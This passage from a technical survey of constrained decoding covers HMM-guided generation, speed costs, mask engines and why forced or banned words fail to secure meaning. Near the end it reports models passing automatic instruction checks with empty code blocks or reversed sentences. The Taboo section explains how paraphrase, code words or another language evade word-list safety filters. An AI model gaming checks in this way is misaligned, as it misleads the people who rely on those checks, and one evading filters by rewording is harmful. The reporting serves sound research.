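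The measurement probably underestimates the problem with masking, because Özgü and colleagues compared probabilities only among the valid texts that the model wrote in 1,000 unconstrained attempts. That comparison might leave out a text such as "Dinner Baan", which the model almost never writes without constraints but masking often produces.

SHIM is also poorly suited to required words. The booking assistant has a different name and time in each request, so SHIM would need new training for each one. And if the model rarely produces the name without a constraint, nearly all the training texts are invalid and there is little to learn from.

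Another option is to train the language model itself, which gives up the advantage of changing only the decoding. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns high probability to "great" and "huge", neither of which the grammar allows. Greedy decoding under a mask picks "real" instead and produces "real disaster", when "major success" was also possible. The training rewards valid outputs that are probable under the original model and from which that model could reconstruct the input. On three tasks, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the original ones when both used greedy masking. The trained models matched or outperformed beam search on two of the three tasks.

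### GeLaTo: a simpler model that can compute the chance

The most direct remedy for required words is to compute *h* exactly on a simpler model that imitates the language model. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea as GeLaTo. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) extended it, as Ctrl-G, to any constraint that a finite-state automaton can express.

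The simpler model is a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each position in the text has one of a fixed number of hidden states. Each hidden state has one probability distribution over tokens and another over the next hidden state. Exact computation is possible because, given the current hidden state, later text doesn't depend on earlier text.

The language model first generates a large number of texts, and the hidden Markov model is trained to make those texts as probable as possible. For GPT2-large, Ctrl-G used 4 million texts and 32,768 hidden states. This step uses no constraint, so the same hidden Markov model works for every later request.

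The program then combines the hidden Markov model with the constraint automaton. Let $h_t(z, s)$ be the chance of success when *t* tokens have appeared, the hidden state is *z* and the automaton is in state *s*. The program computes these values backwards from the maximum length, as Dang and Ermon's program does for diffusion models, but with the hidden state added:

$$h_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{v} p(v \mid z')\, h_{t+1}(z', \delta(s, v))$$

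As before, δ(*s*, *v*) is the automaton's next state after token *v*. The program computes one value for each combination of position, hidden state and automaton state, instead of examining every continuation. Requiring *m* words in any order still takes 2^*m* automaton states, but these only make this calculation larger and don't increase the number of times the language model has to run.

Here is a small invented example with three hidden states. The first produces prepositions such as "at", the second produces names, and the third produces all other words. The text must contain "Baan", which has a probability of 0.25 in the name state, 0.01 in the third state and 0 in the preposition state. After a preposition, the next hidden state is the name state with probability 0.6 and the third state with 0.4. After a name comes the third state. After another word comes a preposition with probability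 0.2 or another word with 0.8. If "Baan" has not appeared yet, these are the chances that it still will:

| Hidden state of the last token | One token left | Two tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| preposition | 0.154 | 0.162 |
| name | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| other word | 0.008 | 0.045 |

The first value is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.01. The last value, 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.008), includes the possibility that the next word is a preposition followed by "Baan".

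During generation, the program works out how probable each hidden state is, given the text so far and the candidate token, and averages the values in the table accordingly. It then multiplies the result by the language model's own probability:

$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(v \mid y_{<t}) \cdot p_{\text{HMM}}(L \mid y_{<t}v)$$

Suppose two more tokens will follow the next one, and the language model gives "at" a probability of 0.2 and "today" 0.4. Multiplying these by 0.162 and 0.045 gives 0.032 and 0.018, so "at" becomes more probable than "today". A mask would allow both words, because either can still lead to "Baan", and would leave "today" twice as probable as "at".

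The formula assumes that the language model's probabilities don't already reflect the constraint. If the model was trained or instructed to use the required words, it already gives them a higher probability, and the product would count the constraint twice. In that case, GeLaTo uses a weighted geometric mean of the language model's next-token probability and the hidden Markov model's conditional next-token probability.

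### What remains guaranteed when the imitation is poor

If no continuation of a text can meet the constraint within the length limit, the automaton cannot reach an accepting state, so the chance of success is exactly 0, whatever the hidden Markov model has learned. The program never chooses a token that leads to such a text. The constraint therefore holds even if the hidden Markov model imitates the language model poorly. An inaccurate chance above 0 only makes the program favour some valid texts more than it should. If every chance above 0 became 1, Ctrl-G would become a mask that blocks only the tokens after which the constraint can't be met within the length limit.

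The hidden Markov model must give at least one valid continuation a probability above 0, or the program has nothing to choose from. The program can never produce a valid continuation that the model gives a probability of 0.

The output is not guaranteed to follow the language model's own conditional distribution. Melcer and colleagues note that the estimates tend to become inaccurate when nearly every continuation quickly breaks the constraint, which is also when masking distorts the probabilities most. Ctrl-G also requires the constraint to be a finite-state automaton, so it cannot enforce a general grammar such as that of a programming language.

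Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Ctrl-G produces better forced text than a masking program. The output had to end in "in the park". The masking program attached the phrase to the end of an incoherent text, which finished with "heavily secured.in the park". Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

On CommonGen, GeLaTo and Ctrl-G used all the required concepts in every sentence. With a version of GPT2-large not trained on the task, BLEU was 28.6 for NeuroLogic with lookahead, 29.0 for GeLaTo and 31.5 for Ctrl-G. With a version trained on the task, the scores were 28.2, 34.1 and 34.4 respectively. Ctrl-G still used every required concept when Zhang and colleagues raised the number to between six and nine.

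They then combined Ctrl-G with TULU2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared it with GPT-4 on continuing a story or inserting a passage between two existing parts. Some requests specified one to three phrases to include and a length in words. Human judges, who did not know the constraints, rated the text's quality from 1 to 5.

| Task | Quality, GPT-4 | Constraints met, GPT-4 | Quality, Ctrl-G | Constraints met, Ctrl-G |
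|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, no constraint | 4.48 | – | 4.13 | – |
| Continue, phrases and length | 4.26 | 59% | 3.96 | 100% |
| Insert, no constraint | 3.79 | – | 3.77 | – |
| Insert, phrases and length | 3.10 | 27% | 3.59 | 100% |

GPT-4 received its constraints as instructions, and newer models would probably follow such instructions more often. The Ctrl-G columns are more informative because they compare the same system with and without constraints. Forcing the phrases and the length lowered Ctrl-G's rating by less than 0.2 points in both tasks. Some of Ctrl-G's quality may come from selection, since the program generated 128 versions of each text and kept the one to which the language model assigned the highest probability. GPT-4 had the same advantage.

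*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how to correct the hidden Markov model's remaining errors. The method combines the hidden Markov model with the automaton to propose tokens for several copies of the text at once. After each token, the program weights each copy to compensate for the difference between the proposed and desired probabilities, then duplicates copies with high weights and drops those with low ones. The results approach the language model's true conditional distribution as the number of copies grows. The same holds when a mask proposes the tokens, but the hidden Markov model's proposals needed far fewer copies on tool calls, required keywords and database queries.

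## What constraints cost in decoding speed

A constraint is expensive mainly when it makes the program run the language model more often, as the searches that force words do by keeping extra hypotheses. A program may also have to build an automaton before it starts and compute a mask at every step. These three costs grow with different quantities:

| Cost | Growth with the number of constraints | Growth with the vocabulary | Growth with the length of the text |
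|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model on extra hypotheses | none to exponential, depending on the search | none | proportional |
| Building the automaton | exponential for words in any order, roughly linear for a list of names | yes, because the program has to match every token | none |
| Computing masks | little | yes, unless the program prepared the masks beforehand | proportional |

A program can reuse an automaton as long as the constraint stays the same. A company that always requests the same JSON fields builds its automaton once, while the booking assistant needs a new one for every request.

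### How long it takes to force words

Post and Vilar timed the translation of single sentences, Papay and Klinger timed the generation of one-sentence stories with five required words, and Chen and colleagues timed their dialogue test.

| Method | Model | Graphics processor | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic beam allocation | recurrent translation model | P100 or V100 (the paper names both) | about 0.2 s | about 0.6 s |
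| Grid beam search | TinyLlama-1.1B | not named | not measured | 21.2 s |
| Fair grid beam search | TinyLlama-1.1B | not named | not measured | 22.0 s |
| Automaton-state beam search | TinyLlama-1.1B | not named | not measured | 46.6 s |
| Left-to-right beam search, names forced | T5-small | A100 | 16:05 min | 22:15 min |
| Control-DAG | parallel model, 79 million parameters | A100 | 2:52 min | 13:14 min |

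Decoding speeds can be compared fairly only within a study, because hardware alone can change them a great deal. Dynamic beam allocation took 1.4 seconds per sentence on an older K80 card, compared with 0.6 on newer hardware.

Dynamic beam allocation was about three times as slow as unconstrained decoding, even though its beam doesn't grow with the number of constraints. The extra time presumably went into collecting candidates, sorting them and tracking phrases. Hu and colleagues later moved much of that work to the graphics processor. Post and Vilar found that their dynamic beam allocation, with a beam of 10, took about as long as grid beam search with one hypothesis per row and produced translations that scored about one BLEU point higher.

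Papay and Klinger ran all three searches with the same model and the same words, so the ratios between their times are informative. Automaton-state beam search kept more than five times as many hypotheses as grid beam search but took only 2.2 times as long, probably because a graphics processor can run the model on many hypotheses at once. Extra hypotheses therefore add little time until the processor is fully occupied. This parallelism helps less as the number of required words grows.

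The fair version spent 0.57 seconds preparing its cost estimates. If that time doubles with each extra word, as the number of automaton states does, preparation would take about as long as the search itself at ten or eleven words. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and larger automata, both grid searches took about 210 seconds per text. The absolute times are a poor guide to how fast an optimised program could be, because 21 seconds is very long for one sentence from a model as small as TinyLlama.

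In Chen and colleagues' dialogue test, forcing names made left-to-right beam search 38% slower. On their data-to-text task, which has fewer required phrases, decoding time rose 7%, from 30:53 to 33:10 minutes on a V100. Both tests processed one input at a time, so they don't show how the methods would compare on a server that handles many requests together.

For Control-DAG, the 2:52 minutes in the table are for greedy decoding. A closer baseline is the time it takes to build the weighted automaton and find its cheapest path without any constraints:

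| Constraints | Dialogue (A100) | Data-to-text (V100) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3:04 | 3:49 |
| required phrases | 5:16 | 9:39 |
| vocabulary | 4:18 | 10:38 |
| length | 3:31 | 5:26 |
| all three | 13:14 | 24:03 |

All three constraints together took almost twice as long on the dialogue test as the 6:57 minutes expected from summing the time each one adds, probably because each intersection enlarges the automaton that the next operation has to process. The model still runs only once per reply, so nearly all the extra time is work on automata. That work used up most of the parallel model's speed advantage over the left-to-right model, which took 13:30 with ordinary greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues expect rewriting parts of their Python program in C to make it faster.

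### The cost of going back

The Antislop sampler keeps only one version of the text, but it has to regenerate part of it whenever a banned phrase appears. On one H100 card, Paech and colleagues measured a 69% drop in throughput with 1,000 banned patterns and a 96% drop with 8,000, so the same amount of text took about 3 times and 25 times as long to generate.

The loss of speed depends on how often the model writes a banned phrase, which can be hundreds of times per text with a long list. The lists tested consisted of phrases that the model overuses, so they triggered the sampler especially often. Paech and colleagues call the figures worst-case values and consider such long lists excessive for most uses.

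Part of the loss comes from the implementation. It requests text from the server in chunks and checks for banned phrases only after each chunk is complete, so when it finds one, it discards everything the model wrote after the phrase. Building the sampler into the server software would avoid some of this waste.

### Building automata quickly

A mask doesn't require extra runs of the model, but the automaton behind it can take a long time to build. Koo and colleagues compared their composition method with the 2024 version of Outlines, using the same computer and the tokenizer of the model Gemma:

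| Constraint | Building the automaton, times faster | Masking at each step, times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 7,970 | 29.5 |
| Date and time | 7,110 | 24.3 |
| IP address | 6,850 | 26.1 |
| Quoted text | 13,400 | 6.5 |
| JSON object | 7,240 | 33.6 |

Outlines needed tens of seconds to prepare a JSON constraint and a few seconds for the others. The system built by Koo and colleagues needed a few milliseconds for JSON and a few hundred microseconds for the rest. Koo and colleagues attribute most of the difference to OpenFST, a heavily optimised library of automata operations. Their system also prepares the detokenising transducer, which is large and depends on the vocabulary, only once for each model.

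For the booking assistant, the delay before each reply matters more than the speed of each step. A customer would notice a delay of several seconds, but not one of less than a millisecond. At each step, Outlines took tens of microseconds and the newer system took a few, and Koo and colleagues call both negligible.

Constraints can also save time. When an automaton permits only one continuation, such as the name of a JSON field, the program can add all of it without generating it token by token. Koo and colleagues mention an extension of Outlines that does this. They also describe a use in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together. Small models make more formatting errors, so constraining their drafts should lead the larger model to accept more of them. The program must store earlier automaton states so that it can return to one when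 the larger model rejects a draft.

### Masks in current software

XGrammar and LLGuidance are two widely used mask engines, which are programs that work out the permitted tokens at each step. XGrammar divides the vocabulary to prepare part of each mask in advance. LLGuidance prepares almost nothing in advance and builds the parts of the automaton it needs during generation. In 2026, Xu and Bouyarmane compared both with their own method, which uses a tree of characters and computes every mask in advance. The task was to choose one item from a list, using Qwen3-8B's tokenizer, which has about 151,000 tokens.

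| Engine | Preparation, 10 items | Preparation, 1,000 items | Preparation, 10,000 items | Mask per token, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 3 ms | 75 ms | 239 ms | 5.8 µs |
| LLGuidance | 1 ms | 3 ms | 24 ms | 85 µs |
| Character tree | 30 ms | 33 ms | 40 ms | 0.65 µs |

The comparison favours the character tree because it handles only lists, while the other two engines can enforce whole grammars. Applying a finished mask to the logits took about another 31 microseconds with every engine, bringing the totals per token for a single request to about 37, 116 and 32 microseconds. One run of the model takes about 10 milliseconds, so even the slowest engine adds only about 1%.

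The best choice depends on how often a list is reused. With 1,000 items, the character tree takes 30 milliseconds longer to prepare than LLGuidance but makes up the difference after about 350 tokens. Preparing the tree for a new list typically takes less than 5 milliseconds if the program has already stored the part that depends only on the tokenizer. Vocabulary size affects preparation time much more than lookup time. Across seven tokenizers with 32,000 to 262,000 tokens, preparation took between 11 and 96 milliseconds, while lookup time rose only from 0.60 to 0.67 microseconds per mask.

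Masks take longer to compute on a busy server, which runs the model for many requests at once but computes a separate mask for each. With 128 requests, XGrammar took about 0.8 milliseconds per step and LLGuidance 3.7, and the graphics processor was idle during that time. The character tree took less than 0.1 milliseconds.

Xu and Bouyarmane also measured complete requests with vLLM. With 256 requests at a time and a list of 1,000 items, the server answered 219 requests per second using the character tree and 7.5 using XGrammar. Faster masks can explain very little of this 29-fold difference, although Xu and Bouyarmane attribute a factor of seven to them. An answer averaged 3.2 tokens, so XGrammar spent about 20 microseconds per request on masks, while the server completed one request every 133 milliseconds. Most of the gap must come from how vLLM ran XGrammar, which included recompiling the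 constraint for each request. The character tree bypassed that part of the software.

The server answered only 104 requests per second without any constraint. Unconstrained answers averaged 8.7 tokens, while the tree ended each answer as soon as the item was complete.

Changing how a prefix tree is stored can also speed it up. Xu and Bouyarmane describe work by Su and colleagues (2026), who turn a tree of tokens into a sparse matrix, a table that stores only its nonzero entries. Graphics processors and similar chips can then look up the next tokens for many hypotheses at once instead of following branches one by one. That work used small vocabularies of about 2,048 item codes, so it didn't have to handle the many ways of splitting ordinary text into tokens.

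### What software and hosted models support

Mask engines have become faster, but software support for searches that force words has shrunk. Transformers, a widely used library for running language models, removed its constraint classes from the core in version 5, released in January 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, the decoding methods behind these classes had moved to the company's online hub because few people used them.

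Constrained beam search is still available there as community code. Users have to name the repository in their program and agree to run its code. In an example from Hugging Face, a model translating "How old are you?" into German has to include the formal pronoun "Sie", which should give "Wie alt sind Sie?". The code also accepts lists of alternatives, such as "scream", "screams" and "screamed", but doesn't work with sampling. Despite its name, it uses a counting-based search, not Anderson and colleagues' algorithm.

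Hugging Face's core library still supports masks. *Generation*, its documentation for version 5.11, describes an option that lets a user supply a function returning the permitted tokens at each step, and cites De Cao and colleagues' work on entity names as its model. This option is enough to implement a prefix tree or a vocabulary constraint. Papay and Klinger have released fair grid beam search as a separate Python library.

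Users of hosted models have fewer choices, because the provider controls decoding. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer structured output, which can restrict a field to a list of values. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, in early 2026 OpenAI allowed up to 1,000 values, Google's Gemini failed at about 120, and Anthropic stopped compiling a constraint after 180 seconds. They infer that Anthropic's time limit allows a few hundred values, but that is uncertain, since XGrammar compiled a list of 100,000 in 2.7 seconds.

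A list with only one value would force a field to be exactly that string, but it could not force the string to appear inside a freely written sentence.

Welleck and colleagues noted that commercial interfaces often let users ban individual tokens. Users can ban whole phrases by running the Antislop sampler outside the provider's server, if the interface follows OpenAI's older text-completion format and returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

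## Why correct words do not ensure correct meaning

Suppose a booking assistant is supposed to confirm a booking, and its reply must include the restaurant's name and the time and use only words from an allowed list. It could meet every constraint by writing "Sorry, Baan Thai House & Wine Bar has no table for two at 11:30 am," if the other words are on the list. An automaton records which required words have appeared, and its state is the same whether the sentence confirms or refuses the booking. Banning "no" and "not" would change little, because the model could still write that the restaurant is fully booked.

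### Misplaced and misread words

Post and Vilar tried forcing words that did not fit the text. In their German example, someone was rumoured to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin. Forcing "is said to" produced a perfect translation, but forcing "weak" produced "One weak point was to have been a high-ranking member from Berlin". The search included "weak" by adding the noun "point", which is not in the German, so the sentence is no longer about a person.

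Forcing "Hamburg" produced "One should have been a high-ranking member from Hamburg", which is as fluent as the unconstrained translation but names the wrong city. The model's score, the average log-probability per word, is little help in detecting this error. The Hamburg sentence scored −1.165. Forcing "powerful" and "is said to" together produced a sentence much closer to the German, "One is said to have been a powerful member from Berlin", but it scored lower, at −1.496.

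Required words usually end up in a sensible place if they belong in the text. When Post and Vilar forced phrases from human translations into a model's output, the phrases' relative positions in the output and in the human translations had a correlation of 0.82. This is good evidence about order, but a word can be in the right part of a sentence and still describe the wrong thing.

Anderson and colleagues published examples of captions that failed even though they included the required words. Given the tags "bed", "couch", "woman" and "girl", the search produced "A woman and a girl couch on a bed", which uses "couch" as a verb. Given "hold", "man", "couch" and "other", it produced "A man holding a couch with other people". This caption is grammatical, but the unconstrained caption described people playing a video game, so the man was more likely holding a controller.

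A required word can also appear in the wrong sense. In their ImageNet test, Anderson and colleagues forced the name of each image's correct category, so the labels themselves were not at fault:

| Forced name | What the name refers to | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| cricket | an insect | A bird standing on top of a cricket field |
| torpedo | a fish, also called the electric ray | Two pictures of a dog and a torpedo |
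| Cardigan | a breed of corgi | A Cardigan and white dog laying on the grass |
| white shark | a fish | A white shark flying through a blue sky |

The constraint specifies only a word's spelling, so the model can use the word in whichever sense it learned best. In the third caption, it used the breed name as a colour. When a category has several names, as the electric ray does, keeping the most probable caption may favour names that are common in another sense. In the last row, the unconstrained caption described a jet in a blue sky, and forcing the correct label replaced the jet but left the sky.

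### When the constraint itself is wrong

A hard constraint forces the model to use the required words even when the list contains a mistake. On images of objects withheld from training, Anderson and colleagues' CIDEr score was 77.5 with the image tagger's top three words and 119.6 with the three words that human captioners had used most often. The second score is inflated because its forced words came from the reference captions, but some of the gap must come from the tagger's errors.

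Accurate tags can also cause errors if several of them describe the same thing. The tags "bus", "street", "green" and "road" led to "A green bus truck driving down a street road". The search had to include both "street" and "road", although either would have been enough. Requiring only one of the two would have avoided this, but a program would first have to detect that they are alternatives.

Names seem ideal for forced words, because many have a fixed translation that a model can't guess from the spelling. The German city of Aachen, for example, is "Aix-la-Chapelle" in French and "Aquisgrán" in Spanish. Post and Vilar found no public dictionary of such names, so they built one from German and English film subtitles. A program marked the people, places and organisations in each pair of subtitles. If a pair contained exactly one name of a given type in each language, the program treated the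 two names as translations. It then kept the most frequent translation of each name.

Forcing the names from this dictionary did not improve translation. Post and Vilar inspected the dictionary and found too many errors. Subtitles are often loose translations, so a line that mentions one person in German may well mention another in English. They suggest that a good dictionary compiled by hand might still help, but they did not test one.

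### Saying the banned thing in other words

Banning a word can remove it from the text without removing its meaning. Jon and colleagues (2023) studied bans in English-to-Czech translation in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*. Czech words have many inflected forms, and the models often produced a different form of the banned word. Training the models with word stems instead of dictionary forms reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

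Rewording can also defeat filters against copying. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocks all word-for-word copying from a model's training data, but the model still produced memorised text in slightly altered form.

The party game Taboo turns this kind of evasion into a skill. A player describes a target word without using certain related words, and the others try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two fairly small language models describe the words on 194 Italian Taboo cards. They compared four ways of enforcing the rules:

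- An instruction listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
- A fixed mask blocked every token that shared its beginning with a forbidden word's stem.
- A backtracking program checked each finished word and went back if its stem was forbidden, much as the Antislop sampler does for phrases.
- Steering changed the model's internal activations to push them away from the features most strongly associated with the forbidden words.

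The table shows the percentage of descriptions that were valid, meaning they did not contain the target word, a forbidden word or a related form. The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b with and without a reasoning stage before the answer.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Instruction | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
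| Fixed mask | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Backtracking | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Steering | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

The mask and the backtracking program removed almost every forbidden word. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the target, which was not on the list. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did this in 17.5% of cases under both methods, compared with 3.1% under the instruction. Adding the target to the list would be easy, but these failures show how a model can comply with a list and still defeat the purpose of the rules.

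Human players then tried to guess the targets from some of the descriptions. They succeeded in 38% of cases when the program had enforced the ban during generation, 31% with steering and 23% with the instruction alone. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking the obvious words pushes a model towards more precise paraphrases, whereas an instruction makes it overcautious. Part of the difference may simply be due to descriptions that contained the target, which made it easy to guess. Such leaks averaged about 10% across the mask and backtracking conditions and 2% with the instruction.

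People described the words far better than the models did. Other players guessed 95% of the targets from spontaneous human descriptions and 85% from carefully written ones. Some of the models' descriptions were fluent but unrelated to the target. For "semolino" (semolina), Gemma, with certain words banned, described a small drop of salty liquid, such as a tear. The researchers marked 25 of the 160 entries in the guessing test as having an inappropriate description.

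The fixed mask also blocked a lot of harmless text. One card forbade the expression "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". The program treated these words as forbidden stems and masked 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza" (width), because it starts with "la".

Steering was meant to suppress ideas rather than spellings, and it was the least reliable of the four methods. Nearly 45% of the steered descriptions shown to people switched out of Italian, usually into English, French or Spanish, compared with about 6% when a program enforced the ban. Switching languages gets around a word list, because an Italian list doesn't contain the English word for the same thing.

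A word list used as a safety filter fails when a model conveys a forbidden idea without using any of the listed words, which is the goal in Taboo. These small models did this about a third of the time with everyday words, and a user who wants to evade the filter can help by asking for synonyms, code words or another language. The list also blocks harmless text. If it contains the name of a poison, it blocks warnings about the poison as well as instructions for using it.

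Word lists work best when the wording itself is the problem, as with a slur, a competitor's brand name or the overused phrases that Antislop removes. If the content is dangerous, a list can catch text that uses obvious words, but catching the rest requires a separate check of what the text means.

### Requiring relations between words

One attempted fix is to constrain how words relate to each other. *Relation-Constrained Decoding for Text Generation* (Chen, Yang and Wan, 2022) proposed constraints that each consist of two words and a relation between them. The relation can be factual, such as Dallas being Elliot See's birthplace, or grammatical. For example, a constraint might require "fancy" to modify "phone" directly. "What a fancy phone!" meets this constraint, but "This phone is fancy" does not, because the two words have a different grammatical relation.

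The RESEAL algorithm builds on dynamic beam allocation. When a candidate token would complete a pair of words, a separate program estimates the probability that the two words would have the required relation. If this probability is at least 0.5, the token keeps its original probability. Otherwise, RESEAL lowers the token's probability, most sharply when the relation is almost certainly wrong. For example, "phone" passes this test after "What a fancy", but "fancy" fails it after "This phone is". RESEAL also groups hypotheses by the number of correct relations they contain instead of the number of required words.

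The main test used grammatical relations drawn at random from annotated English sentences. All methods in the table used the same language model, which had been trained on the task and received the relations as input. An independent parser then checked whether each relation appeared in the output.

| Method | Required words present (%) | Relations correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 97.1 | 69.7 |
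| Dynamic beam allocation | 99.8 | 67.4 |
| NeuroLogic | 98.9 | 71.7 |
| Dynamic beam allocation, best of 20 by relations | 99.9 | 74.9 |
| RESEAL | 99.6 | 79.3 |
| Original human sentences | 100 | 81.5 |

Forcing the words with dynamic beam allocation made almost all of them appear but slightly reduced the share of correct relations. RESEAL raised that share by nearly 12 points compared with dynamic beam allocation. This was close to the score of the human sentences, which is below 100% because the parser's output sometimes differs from the human annotations. Without the lowered probabilities, RESEAL's share fell to 70.9%, and without the new grouping it fell to 74.3%.

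A sentence can have the right grammar and still make the wrong claim. In one example, the constraints linked "thought" to "'s" and "'s" to "charges". The original sentence was "I always thought there's no custom charges for gifts". RESEAL generated "I thought there's some charges, but I was wrong". Both required relations are present, but the first speaker expected no charges and the second expected some. The constraints did not include "no", so the algorithm could leave it out.

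The repair also depends on two outside inputs, an accurate relation checker and the right choice of relations. In a test on summarising sentences, a program predicted which relations each summary should keep. Using these predictions as constraints raised the overlap with human summaries on one dataset from 40.4 to 43.8 on a 100-point measure. When the relations came from the human summaries themselves, the score was 69.4. That score is inflated because the constraints reveal parts of the answer, but it suggests that choosing what to say is harder than enforcing it.

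### Asking for the words and checking the result

Current language models can follow an instruction to use certain words, unlike the translation and captioning models of 2016 to 2018. A program can therefore put the constraint in the prompt, check the text and prompt the model to correct any errors. *SRS-Stories* (Kamzela, Lango and Dušek, 2025) compared this approach with constrained beam search on a task with both lexical and vocabulary constraints.

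Their system writes stories for language learners. Each story must use each of ten new words at least three times, and all its other words must be ones the learner already knows. In the tests, a simulated learner knew every word at one level of an official or frequency-based list, and the new words came at random from the next level. The main model was Llama 3.1 70B.

In the simplest version, the model is prompted to write a story of 500 to 750 words that makes the meaning of the new words clear. An ordinary program then reduces each word in the story to its dictionary form and looks it up. The program lists the unknown words, and the model rewrites the story without them. This cycle runs five times because further rounds brought little improvement.

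For comparison, Kamzela and colleagues forced the new words with Hugging Face's constrained beam search and masked unwanted words with a separate function. The table gives the English results. The automatic measures are averages over 200 lower-intermediate stories per method, and the human ratings come from 50 stories per method.

| Measure | Measured by | Constrained beam search | Prompting and rewriting |
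|---|---|---|---|
| New words used at least once (%) | program | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| Average uses of each new word | program | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| Unknown words (%) | program | 6.71 | 0.64 |
| Grammar (1–5) | language model | 3.22 | 4.05 |
| Coherence (1–5) | language model | 3.82 | 4.22 |
| Interest (1–5) | language model | 3.92 | 4.01 |
| Grammar (1–5) | people | 3.56 | 4.08 |
| Coherence (1–5) | people | 3.96 | 3.92 |
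| Interest (1–5) | people | 3.23 | 2.94 |
| Use of the new words (1–5) | people | 1.24 | 3.88 |
| Overall quality (1–5) | people | 3.24 | 3.08 |

The methods differed most strikingly in how well their stories used the new words. Both included about 95% of them, but people gave the constrained stories only 1.24 out of 5 for showing what the words mean. To check that the raters were paying attention, the researchers also included a damaged story with none of the new words, and its English version scored 1.10. A learner would therefore get almost nothing from the forced words. Kamzela and colleagues found that the constrained stories sometimes just listed the new words out of context.

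The other quality scores are less clear. The judge model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored the prompted stories higher on all three measures. Human raters also scored them higher on grammar, but their ratings for coherence, interest and overall quality did not differ significantly. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings in English (0.46 to 0.56), and hardly at all in Polish.

The comparison is also weak evidence about hard constraints in general, because the baseline did not fully enforce either constraint. A search that guarantees its required words should include all of them, but this one included only 94.9%. Kamzela and colleagues do not explain the gap. The search may have counted a required string inside a longer word, while the checking program looked only at whole words. A length limit is a less likely cause, since the limit was 4,096 tokens and the stories averaged 539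 words. Unknown words could still appear because the baseline masked a list of unwanted words, and no such list can cover every word that a model can spell. An automaton built from the allowed words would have reduced the rate of unknown words to zero.

Prompting can also fail, because the model can remove a required word while replacing an unknown one. One published story was supposed to teach words including "reluctant", "tuition" and "unexpectedly", but the final text contains none of these three. It does contain the odd phrase "initially uncertain to support her idea", which looks like the result of rewriting "reluctant".

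Small changes to the procedure could make this much worse. When the researchers marked the unknown words in the text instead of listing them, lower-advanced English stories kept only 36% of the new words. In Chinese, the basic procedure held unknown vocabulary to 1.7% but kept only 19% of the new words. Asking for synonyms first raised that to 80%, but also raised unknown vocabulary to 7.3%. A program that checks only for unknown words would have accepted many stories that taught the learner almost nothing new.

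### Many instructions at once

A booking assistant's prompt may also specify length, tone and format. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) measured how adding instructions affects compliance. The study gave 15 models between one and twelve instructions at a time, drawn from 36 types that a program could check. With eight instructions, the models followed each one about 41% of the time on average, but all eight only 5.7% of the time. The rate of following every instruction fell below 50% at seven instructions for the best model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Newer models may do better.

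Instructions about words succeeded much more often than most others. When given alone, an instruction to include certain words succeeded 98% of the time, as did one to avoid a certain word. Averaged across all numbers of instructions, the success rates were 80% for including words and 90% for avoiding one. The averages were lower for instructions that require counting, at 54% for writing a given number of sentences and 40% for a given number of paragraphs. These results are encouraging for the booking assistant, whose two phrases are easy to include, but a 2% failure rate is still high for a system that handles thousands of bookings.

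Checking and trying again helps less than one might expect. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds would be

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With *p* = 0.3 and five attempts, the formula gives an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. In Vasileva's test of five attempts per prompt, the improvement was about two-fifths of what the formula predicts. Nearly all the attempts were worded differently, but the model tended to fail on the same prompts each time. Retries and self-correction let a model handle one or two more instructions at most, and planning the answer first made no consistent difference.

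Models can also pass an automatic check without doing anything useful. One instruction asked for code blocks, and 82% of the responses that passed its check contained empty ones, including every passing response from GPT-5.5. Another instruction asked for sentence lengths that read the same forwards and backwards, and in 19% of the passing responses the model had copied sentences in reverse order. Both checks were strict and correct as written, like an automaton that accepts "no table at 11:30 am".

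Some prompts contained contradictory instructions, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". The models tended to include the word and break the letter rule. Intersecting automata for the two rules would have exposed the conflict before the models generated anything.

Instructions can be enough to enforce a simple ban, but the output may still leave out much of what it should include. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave models 58 word puzzles, each allowing only seven letters. No final answer in any of 39 configurations used a forbidden letter, but the best configuration found only 68% of the valid words, and the best open model found 23%. The models often missed ordinary words with unusual spellings, such as "data" and "loll", which most human players found.

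### Reasoning freely before constraining the answer

A constraint that applies from the first token can interfere with how a model works out its answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the model reason in free text and imposes the constraint only afterwards. When the model produces the end-of-text token, the program turns on a mask instead of stopping, and the model writes its final answer in JSON.

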